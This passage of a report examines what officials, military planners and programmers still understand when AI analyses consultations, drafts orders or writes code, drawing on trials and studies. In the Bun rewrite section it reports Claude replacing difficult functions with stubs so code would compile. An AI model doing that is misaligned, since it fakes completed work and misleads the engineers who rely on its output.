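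The AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Water Commission in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Department for Transport estimates that its own tool has saved 15,000 hours on 200,000 responses. This assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously, but the department says officials sometimes analyse only a sample in very large consultations. In those cases, the tool includes responses that officials would have left out, but saves less time than the estimate suggests.

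### What officials miss when they stop reading

None of these evaluations tested what officials knew about the responses afterwards. The Scottish trial couldn't have shown what officials miss when they don't read the responses, because the officials in that trial read all of them.

Officials may learn from agreeing on the themes, which was the hardest part. Four of them did this over several tiring rounds. They split a theme on "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic because they knew what decisions were coming. Makinson and colleagues call the process cumbersome and want to streamline it. But when officials argue over whether two complaints are the same, they are deliberating about what the public said, and a smoother process could easily remove that argument.

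Counting themes also hides unusual replies. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), by a consultation specialist, notes that one stakeholder's insight has often swung an argument. The nurse with the Monday patients would be counted as one of perhaps 300 people under "safety concerns". The Department for Transport's tool also looks for rare themes, which should help, but it could still miss a rare fact inside a common theme.

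The Water Commission's team dealt with this partly by manually reviewing stakeholders' responses in detail. That was sensible, but if other teams copy it, staff will read the responses from organisations that have policy staff, and a model will read those from most individuals.

When Greater Cambridge let people opt out of having AI summarise their consultation responses, around 5 per cent did, and staff analysed those responses manually. These people may have worried about their data, or wanted a person to read what they wrote. The rest either didn't mind or didn't notice the option.

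### The case for letting AI read

Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says departments often rely on outside consultants to process responses, which can cost up to £100,000 per consultation and take months. As with outsourced plans and environmental statements, officials who only ever saw a consultant's summary lose little if a model writes it.

One official reading 50,000 responses at two minutes each would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year. In practice a team would divide them up, and nobody would read them all. With a tool like Consult, an official could pick out every answer that mentions infections and read those sixty carefully. She could also check in a minute whether an anecdote a colleague cites is typical. The Scottish officials said the time they saved let them concentrate on what the responses meant for policy.

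AI could let officials consider far more of what the public says than they ever did before, but only if they read the responses. In May 2025 the UK government announced in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that its Consult tool would soon handle major consultations "without officials manually reviewing every response individually". The Department for Transport thinks checking how its tool assigned themes should be optional, and would rather have staff review the themes and read responses to find good quotations. Staff who read responses to find quotations for an existing summary are unlikely to change their minds much.

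In other arrangements, people still read more of the responses themselves. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government project in which AI helped summarise the responses but people still read and checked every one. For a consultation on Britain's railways, transport officials analysed the responses themselves and used the AI's themes only as a cross-check. This saves less time, but it catches things the officials missed, and they still know what people wrote.

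Consult still had a waiting list in July 2026, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for full rollout across government. There is still time to test whether officials who use the dashboard understand the public's arguments as well as officials who read a few hundred replies.

### When AI writes the responses

Language models remove the most obvious sign of a fake campaign, copied or nearly copied comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a version of GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments received, then told the agency and withdrew them. Weiss's paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, reports that people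 asked to tell them from real comments did no better than chance.

Agencies can fight fraud by checking identities, but that doesn't help when a real person asks a model to write a letter and sends it under her own name. A British service called Objector, for example, looks for grounds to oppose a planning application and drafts the objection.

AI help with writing submissions can benefit participants. Yao, who otherwise worries about delegation, accepts that AI can expand people's agency by translating for them or supporting disabled users. With this help, a resident who reads little English can object in terms that a planner has to take seriously. She might also learn some planning law by questioning the model about its draft.

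Or she might type "stop the flats" and send whatever the model writes. The letter would contain good arguments that she has never considered and couldn't defend at a public meeting. The planner would learn little from it about how much she cares, since it took her a minute. It would also leave out the most useful thing she knows, perhaps that the junction floods every November, unless the model prompted her for it or she thought to mention it.

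Councils that receive many more such letters will need AI to read them. Greenwich already had to process 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and revise its plan within three months. If one model writes an objection and another summarises it, a sound argument may still reach the council. But the resident hasn't worked it out and the planner hasn't read it, so neither learns much.

### Asking a model instead of the public

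To save time, a government could ask a model how people would respond instead of consulting them. The best-known test of this is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and the researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched the person's actual answer about 69 per cent of the time. Participants matched their own answers only about 81 per cent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as they were. When given only basic facts such as age, sex and political views, the model scored about 71 per cent on the same scale.

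Other results are much less impressive. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) simulated people using their answers to long questionnaires, then compared the simulations' answers with the real people's in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's averaged only about 0.2. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones, and were more accurate for better-educated, richer and politically moderate people. Simulations may therefore be weakest for some of the groups that are already hard to reach in consultations.

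Newer models will probably do better, but even a perfect simulation of a survey would give officials only part of what a consultation does. A minister could learn from it that beauticians will hate the licence fee, but not about the nurse's Monday patients unless someone had already recorded them, because a model can't observe what happened in a clinic last week. The simulations in Park's study were good because someone had first interviewed each person for two hours.

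The accuracy of a simulation matters even less for what participants get from a consultation. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that a model could predict exactly what a citizen would have said and still deprive her of a voice. The beautician whose simulated double opposed the fee did not take part, had no chance to change her mind and can't ask how officials answered her objection.

Simulated respondents could still improve real consultations. Officials could test their questions on a thousand of them and fix the confusing ones before anybody has to answer. They could also look for unexpected objections in the simulated answers, then ask the people affected whether they share them.

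### AI as a mediator

Some researchers use models to help people deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). In a typical session, about five people in Britain each wrote down a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements of the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system gave the group the statement with the most support across these predicted rankings. Members then wrote criticisms, which the system used to produce a revised statement.

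The experiments involved 5,734 participants. People who compared the AI's statements with a human mediator's preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the successful statements took account of minority criticisms instead of only repeating the majority's view. The researchers repeated the exercise with a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK.

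The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the 56 per cent doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled facilitator. The members also never spoke to each other. They had to state a view and criticise a draft, which is more than people do when a model simulates them, but nobody had to answer another member's objection directly. The model found the compromise for them, and the group might have learned something by finding it themselves.

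In other systems, people do the talking. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly selected citizens online to discuss fraudulent advertisements. They talked in small video groups, where software from Stanford University managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet members to join in. Taiwan passed a law against online fraud that summer, though it may well have done so without the consultation.

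Dembrane, a Dutch start-up, records small groups on their own phones, transcribes the conversations and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room. Participants can then challenge the AI's account of what they said. Consultation Guru reports that the company claims almost 3,000 projects and about 6,000 hours of recorded dialogue in two years, including work for Amsterdam and Vienna and for a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg. These figures measure use and don't show whether anyone deliberated better.

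Letting participants correct the summary is a good idea that written consultations could copy. A council could send each respondent the one-line summary of her comment that its planners will see, and give her a week to object. A resident who typed "stop the flats" would at least have to read the argument made in her name, and planners would learn which summaries people thought were wrong.

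## Military staff planning with language models

Armed forces state in their manuals that they value planning partly for its effect on the planners. They also expect most plans to go wrong. Military staffs now use language models for some of this planning, so they have a practical reason to ask which parts of the work prepare people for plans going wrong.

### What Eisenhower meant

On 14 November 1957 President Eisenhower said, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." According to the Eisenhower Library, he was speaking to the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilian executives who would take government posts in an emergency. He said he had heard the remark long ago in the Army. *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), a blog post that reprints research by the website Quote Investigator, quotes a 1950 letter in which he credited a similar saying about peacetime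 plans to "a very successful soldier", whom he didn't name.

*Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reprints more of the speech. Before the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth set its exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought this was silly and switched to maps of places where the Army "just might fight a battle", such as Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

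Eisenhower argued that emergencies are by definition unexpected, so the first step is to discard the old plans. But people who haven't been planning can't start again intelligently, because they aren't "steeped in the character of the problem". His claim is that planning prepares the people who do it, which is narrower than the slogan. He was talking about plans made long before an emergency, and he gave no reason to think that a plan for tomorrow morning is worthless. His story is also a slightly odd example, since officers who had trained on the French maps would have known the ground.

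The U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual *Planning* describes planning as a learning process that should improve later decisions even if nobody carries out the plan as written. The military commentator William Lind apparently called the idea that planning matters more than the plan "absurd". Donnell replied in *On Planning*, a letter to the *Marine Corps Gazette*, that the understanding people gain from planning helps them make later decisions faster.

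Marine expeditionary units aim to begin an assigned task within six hours. They can do this partly because they plan and rehearse likely missions, such as disaster relief, before they deploy.

### How a staff makes a plan

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) divides planning into six steps. The Army's version has seven but involves much the same work. Suppose a brigade has orders to take control of a town with a bridge.

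1. **Framing the problem.** The commander and staff work out what the higher headquarters wants, what they know about the enemy, the ground and the local people, and what they are assuming. The commander then states an intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the result it should achieve. Here the purpose might be to let supply convoys cross the river.
2. **Developing options.** The staff sketch several courses of action, such as entering the town from the south or crossing upstream first. The engineer says she has equipment for only one temporary bridge. The logistics officer says his fuel trucks can't use the upstream track.
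3. **Wargaming.** The staff play through each option against officers who act as the enemy. If the "enemy" blocks the main road, the logistics officer has to say how long the brigade can last without fuel, and everybody in the room hears the answer.
4. **Comparing and deciding.** The commander picks an option and accepts its risks. The staff find out why he rejected the others.
5. **Writing the order.** The staff turn the decision into tasks, timetables and annexes, and check that these agree with each other and with the orders of other units.
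6. **Handing over.** The staff brief the people who will carry out the order. In confirmation briefs, subordinate commanders explain back what they think they have to do and why.

Officers learn each other's constraints mostly while they develop and wargame the options, and they learn the commander's intent from the framing, the decision and the handover. They need both once the plan breaks down. If the bridge in the town collapses, a battalion commander who knows that the purpose was to get convoys across can look for another crossing without waiting for instructions. If she also knows about the fuel trucks, she won't choose the upstream track. This report calls such knowledge shared understanding, and the corporate studies of shared priorities measured part of it.

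The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists four purposes of the war game. Three are to test and improve the options, and the fourth is to better understand the problem and its environment. A model that wargamed the options by itself overnight could serve the first three very well.

The steps also overlap more than the list shows. Marine planners distinguish conceptual planning, which sets the aims and the broad approach, from detailed planning, which covers things like loading and schedules. Details can force a change of concept. For example, an officer working out the timetable may discover that the second battalion can't reach the river before dark, so the staff have to go back to the options.

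Many staffs don't fully carry out this process. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a guide to division planning for large-scale combat, reports that division staffs struggle to fill their planning cells and to understand what each cell should do. AI may therefore be replacing some work that taught people very little.

### A brigade staff at Fort Polk

The most detailed account of language models in this process comes from three captains on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. They used AI tools during an exercise at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where the staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinate units, so 23 hours is just within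 the limit for an operation three days away.

The captains found AI most useful for five jobs:

- It extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the staff send their battalions a usable warning order within an hour.
- It drafted the analysis of the mission, so that the operations officer started from a structured document and not from marked-up notes.
- It turned speech into a formal order. The lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour after that, the staff had a first draft.
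- It built timelines and other planning products and updated them whenever the plan changed.
- It generated awkward questions for the staff to answer, such as what would happen if the leading unit got through 30 minutes early.

The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer developed the options by hand at the map, without AI. The captains call this their most important finding, but they chose to work this way and didn't test what would have happened if a model had proposed options too.

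When a language model turns a spoken plan into a written order, officers still seem to learn most of what they would from writing the order themselves. Before the model wrote the order, the plans officer had to explain the whole operation aloud to colleagues who could interrupt. Typing the order might have taken hours longer without teaching those officers much more.

The tools got unit names wrong, reversed the order of lines on the map, invented control measures (the named lines and points that coordinate units) and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, but nobody knows how many others they missed. Newer models should make fewer errors.

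The captains say 23 hours is much faster than most brigades manage under this kind of pressure, but the exercise had no comparison brigade. They also didn't test what the staff or the battalion commanders understood about the plan. They mainly argue that AI gave people more time to think, but they don't report how many hours went into wargaming or rehearsal.

### Marines who asked each other instead

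*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), an article in *War on the Rocks*, describes a trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. During the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students had access to a language model in four planning exercises. The college tracked its use with surveys and the vendor's usage data.

Students used the model most at the start, when analysing the mission and looking for many ideas. Fewer used it later, although those who did reported better answers. Students also used it more when working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was keen to use it when he was assigned to be a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialty and found that they already knew most of what the model produced.

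Small groups often didn't use the model at all, because members asked each other questions instead. Chapa and Cantu treat this as an obstacle. They recommend prompt templates and fixed checkpoints where a team must bring in AI output, so the model becomes part of the group's work.

If planning is supposed to teach officers about each other, though, those students were doing it properly. An artillery officer who asks a model about fuel consumption gets a good general answer. If he asks the logistics officer, he may also learn that half her trucks are awaiting repair and that she thinks the timetable is unrealistic. The model is clearly better when the team has no logistics officer, which could easily happen in the college's smaller exercises. Checkpoints could work well if the group has to argue about the output, but they could also use up time members would have spent talking to each other.

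Chapa and Cantu measured how often students used the model and what they thought of its answers. They don't report testing whether team members understood their plan or agreed on it.

### The Air Force compares people with AI

The US Air Force has run more formal comparisons in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They concern battle management, where crews choose, often within minutes, which aircraft and other resources to use for a task. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the first two experiments, and Henley's Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers the third.

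| Experiment | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| First, summer 2025 | No time given | About seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| Second, summer 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, not all of them workable |
| Third, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, with 48 per cent of options viable | Under a minute, with 97 per cent viable for the best tool |

Accounts of the second experiment differ in emphasis. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's options weren't necessarily all workable, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the options people produced had similar faults. Developers had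 only two weeks to build the tools, and a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90.

The 97 per cent in the third experiment is for the best tool from seven teams, and Henley doesn't give the average. People may have scored low partly because of the scenario, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes as a type that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. The test is still fair, since wars also contain situations that nobody trained for. Models have improved quickly since then, so it is safest to assume that AI can now produce better options than most crews for problems of this kind.

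The experiments provide much less evidence about operators' understanding. In the second experiment, researchers measured the speed, number and quality of options, and collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. The published results don't show whether operators could explain why an option was good, or whether two members of a crew would have changed it in the same way when something went wrong. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers the latest experiment, from 2026. A researcher there said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources, but the article gives no figures.

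Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew can discuss that many options, so software has to narrow them down, and the crew may never find out which ones the software removed or why.

A crew with 19 minutes doesn't deliberate much, so automating its planning would remove less deliberation than automating that of a brigade staff with a day. The Air Force results are good evidence that AI can produce tactical options quickly, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if it replaced a staff's longer discussions.

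### Fluent plans and unmade choices

Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, thinks the greater danger is a plan that reads well but avoids the hard decisions. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) draws on his headquarters' regular use of language models to plan campaigns, each of which is a series of operations.

A model might draft an order for a brigade to secure a bridge, protect the townspeople and keep its reserves ready. These are all sensible aims, but the order doesn't specify which comes first if there are only enough trucks for one. The commander has to make that choice and answer for it, so more data won't settle it. Denzel argues that slow drafting used to make planners dwell on such questions. Now they can have a balanced, coherent plan before anybody has set a priority, and he says he has seen staffs treat AI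 recommendations as a substitute for a decision.

Staffs wrote vague, balanced plans long before AI, as Denzel acknowledges. He also found that models can help to expose the problem. His team had them describe the headquarters' purpose in several different ways. Each description was coherent, but each neglected part of the job, which ranges from military readiness to diplomacy. The planners compared where the descriptions failed and advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one. (This looks a little like the balance he warns against, but he says it let the commander set clear priorities within each role.)

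The Fort Polk captains would agree with much of this. They also want the commander to make the important choices, and they would forbid AI to write the commander's intent unless a person explicitly validates it. They differ from Denzel mainly in emphasising that slow drafting tires people out and takes time away from the real thinking. A staff that spends four hours making its tables match, for example, has less time to wargame. When the brigade finishes early, the battalions also get longer to plan and rehearse, which may matter more than anything the brigade staff learned from formatting an order.

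The captains' argument is strongest for work that involves no choices, but it is hard to know in advance which work that is. Suppose the plans officer points at the map and says the second battalion will wait "about here". A person writing the order would have to ask where. A model might invent a line and give it a plausible name. The captains list invented control measures like this as factual errors, but the model may have invented some of them where nobody had made a decision. A better model might put the line somewhere sensible, and then the section chiefs would have no error to catch. It could also ask where the battalion should wait, and the staff would have to decide.

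### How the Army could find out

The Army could test both sides' predictions at a training centre, where staffs plan under time pressure and an opposing force then disrupts their plans. Several brigades would receive the same mission and planning time. One group would write its orders without AI, a second would use AI as the Fort Polk staff did, and a third would use it the same way but have to spend the hours saved on wargaming and rehearsal. Observers would record how each staff spent its time, and independent judges would rate the orders.

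Before the operation, researchers would question the officers separately about its priorities and risks, as in the test proposed for company managers. They could also score the confirmation briefs that subordinate commanders already have to give. During the operation, the opposing force would block a road or cut communications in a way the order didn't cover, and the researchers would see whether the battalions made compatible decisions.

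If Denzel is right, officers who used AI without the extra wargaming would have good orders but disagree about what came first. If the captains are right, the same officers would have spent more time on wargaming and rehearsal without being told to, and would cope at least as well as those who wrote everything themselves. If only the third group did well, that would suggest that AI saves useful time but that commanders have to protect it.

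Comparing a few brigades wouldn't give a precise answer, because some commanders are much better than others. The Army could improve the comparison by having each staff plan one operation with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. As a much easier first step, it could ask the officers in its next AI-assisted exercise to write down the commander's intent from memory, then compare their answers.

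## Software written by AI and what its owners still understand

A company may keep a program for twenty years, whereas a brigade needs its order for a few days. The company may change the program every month to reflect new tax rates, add features customers want and fix bugs, so somebody has to understand it long after the first version works. Language models have taken over more of the writing in software than in planning or rulemaking, and researchers have tested what programmers understand afterwards.

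### A program as a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the code is secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

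A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part deals with in the outside world and why it is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, she can see which existing part it resembles, and so where it belongs.

Naur's best example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B was highly motivated and had the full code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. But several of its major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's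 help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that documentation can't fully convey a program's theory, and that newcomers have to learn it by working closely with people who have it. Once the team that has it breaks up, he called the program dead, even if it still runs and produces useful results. The loss shows when somebody asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

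All this rests on a few stories from Naur and people he knew. Group B may simply have been worse at writing compilers.

Programmers also pass on the theory through code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the program. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied review at Microsoft in 2013 and found that it was less about defects than people expected and also spread knowledge and kept teams aware of each other's work. A reviewer who asks why a function waits two seconds may learn that the server at the other end is slow. If one model writes the change and another reviews it, the program may have fewer defects, but neither programmer learns about the slow server.

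In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) recommends human review partly because it spreads understanding, but she gives no figures for how much. She also warns that programmers who each consult their own AI can lose track of who on the team knows what. The Marine students who asked each other instead of the model avoided this problem, but nobody seems to have measured it in software teams.

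### Learning a library with and without AI

The best-known experiment tested whether people learn a new tool while AI helps them use it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

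The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. A current agent would save far more time, but its users might learn even less, since they wouldn't have to work out what to ask.

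Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
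| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the first three rows did about as well as the group without AI, or better. The two top scorers worked almost exactly like the four who had the assistant write everything, except that they then asked questions about the result. These groups are tiny, though. People also chose their own approach, so the more skilled or curious programmers may have asked better questions.

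In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned to program with an AI code generator were then tested without it. They did as well as beginners who had learned without one, and a week later they did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. This is only a correlation, and the study had to infer AI use from how people practised. Better data is scarce. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the datasets with millions of AI conversations don't record what anyone learned,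 and the experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most.

### Understanding code that already works

A programmer can know a library well without understanding her own program. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood specific programs. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. They had to revise any code that failed the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted bugs in all three pieces and asked the participants, who had not expected this, to find them.

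| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The code had to pass tests first, so this comparison mostly isolates the objection that nobody understands a document even if it is right. People who used AI understood their code less well than people who wrote it by hand, but their understanding was much closer to that group's than to that of people who had never seen the code.

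They also came out well ahead on time. AI saved them about ten minutes of writing and cost them an extra 30 seconds in the bug hunt, so they could have gone through some twenty such hunts before losing the time they had gained. (They would have missed a few more bugs along the way.)

This is encouraging for users of AI, but each program was a single method, and people searched it soon after writing it. Several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. The model was also fairly weak. Given the description of one task, a grade calculator, it failed on its first attempt all ten times, so people had to get involved. A current model would probably get that task right the first time. One participant already described the risk of moving on once the tests pass: "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

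In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half of them used an agent that edits the program directly. The other half also had AI, but only a chatbot that gave generic snippets of up to five lines, so they wrote most of the code themselves.

Students who used the agent finished sooner and with fewer faults than the others, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. Those who had used it before did only slightly better than the others, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

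Some of the questions put the agent's users at a disadvantage that matters little in practice. For example, students had to pick out from a list the functions their code contained, which an owner can look up. The agent's users did not do clearly worse on questions about what would happen to the website if a given piece of code changed. They still had trouble extending the program, perhaps because the questions showed them the relevant code, while in the extension task they had to find it. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a survey of 33 students whose agents had written their code, 61 per cent said they didn't know where each feature was, and 55 per cent said they couldn't change the code without the agent.

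Agents also hid differences between the students. Weak programmers who used one handed in code as accurate as that of strong programmers, but understood it less well. A manager would struggle to tell from the code how well a programmer understood it, just as a regulator would struggle to tell from a polished safety case how well a company understood its risks. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that companies will mistake such output for ability and stop training people, but offers no new data.

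The evidence from smaller trials is less consistent. Oertel and colleagues say that a 21-person trial by Alakmeh and others found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) cites the same trial as evidence that people who let AI steer them were much worse at explaining their work. Both descriptions can be right, because people who rely heavily on AI may understand much less while average comprehension hardly changes.

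### Cognitive debt

Many programmers now call this loss "cognitive debt". Oertel and colleagues credit the term to Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and used the term for something that happens in one person's head. Storey (2026) applied it to software in a February blog post, where she described it as "gaining traction recently" and did not claim to have coined it.

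The phrase "cognitive debt" extends a metaphor from 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared shipping messy code to taking on debt, because the team saves time now but has to do extra work later. Storey uses it to mean the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software, which can happen even when the code is clean. Her example is a student team that built a product quickly and by week seven or eight couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

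Tavantzis and colleagues define the debt as the gap between how much a team understands and how much its work requires it to understand. This definition is more useful, because no team understands everything in a large program and most don't need to. Their review of 76 sources, largely by practitioners, collects complaints about software that is harder to maintain and knowledge that is scattered. It can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers found their sources by searching for phrases such as "loss of understanding".

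Some practitioners think the new name is unnecessary. Storey (2026) reports that Michael Würsch and others think teams with clear specifications, careful reviews and good tests shouldn't lose this knowledge. She agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes it easy to add code faster than even a disciplined team can understand it.

The debt metaphor also somewhat overstates the problem. Borrowers have to repay money, but a team may never need to understand a program that it never changes, or that a later model can change safely by itself.

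### Half a million lines in eleven days

The large AI rewrites of 2026 seem to show that a team can replace a whole program without losing control of it. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic owns Bun and employs its creator, Jarred Sumner, who used the company's model Claude in May 2026 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, that the work cost roughly $165,000, and that the new version went into the main codebase after 11 days. He thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. One engineer also directed most of GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent.

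Nobody could carefully read the million added lines in that time. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and checked the resulting guide. Two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each batch of code. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the old and new code side by side. When he saw a recurring problem, such as Claude replacing difficult functions with stubs to get code to compile, he changed the instructions.

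Sumner says his team finds the new code very similar to the old, and that "Anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code." This is plausible, because Claude translated the program file by file and kept its architecture, and Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. So Bun is good evidence that people who have a program's theory no longer need to type the code, but it doesn't show that they can do without the theory.

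Sumner's claim has an exception. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check always runs, but Rust removes its version of that check from the released program, along with anything inside it. One such instruction told Bun's development server to track a file, so automatic reloading broke for some users but worked in the developers' own test version. Somebody who knew the old code well could easily have missed the error.

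The new version has held up well so far. By July it had fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, and Claude had carried out 11 rounds of security review. An automated tool feeds Bun's parsers odd inputs and sends any bugs it finds to Claude, and people review the fixes. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new Bun since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices.

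But this was only two months of maintenance, by people who already knew the old program. The team plans to make the code more like ordinary Rust. As they do, what they remember of the Zig version will become less useful, and they will have to learn the new structure to keep understanding the code.

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), said Bun had shown that it could switch to almost any programming language in a week or two. This makes Naur's advice to discard old code much easier to follow. However, Sumner could trust the result because Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a third language, that recorded what the program should do. A company with an old billing system and few tests could get a translation just as quickly, but it would struggle to tell whether the new system still billed people correctly.

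### Asking the model instead of remembering

Owners of an AI-written program can make a strong case that they don't need to carry its theory in their heads, because a model can read all the code and explain any part of it in seconds. Naur pictured people doing the slow, frustrating work of recovering a theory from code, and his verdict of "strictly impossible" now looks too pessimistic. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) shows that agents can still struggle to understand code, but they will probably get better at it.

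Some questions about software can't be answered from its code. Suppose an online shop's software cancels any order left unpaid after three days. A model can find that rule easily, but it can't tell why the limit is three days and not ten unless somebody recorded the reason. Storey calls such missing reasons "intent debt". If a model picked the number while filling in the details of a vague request, there may never have been a reason.

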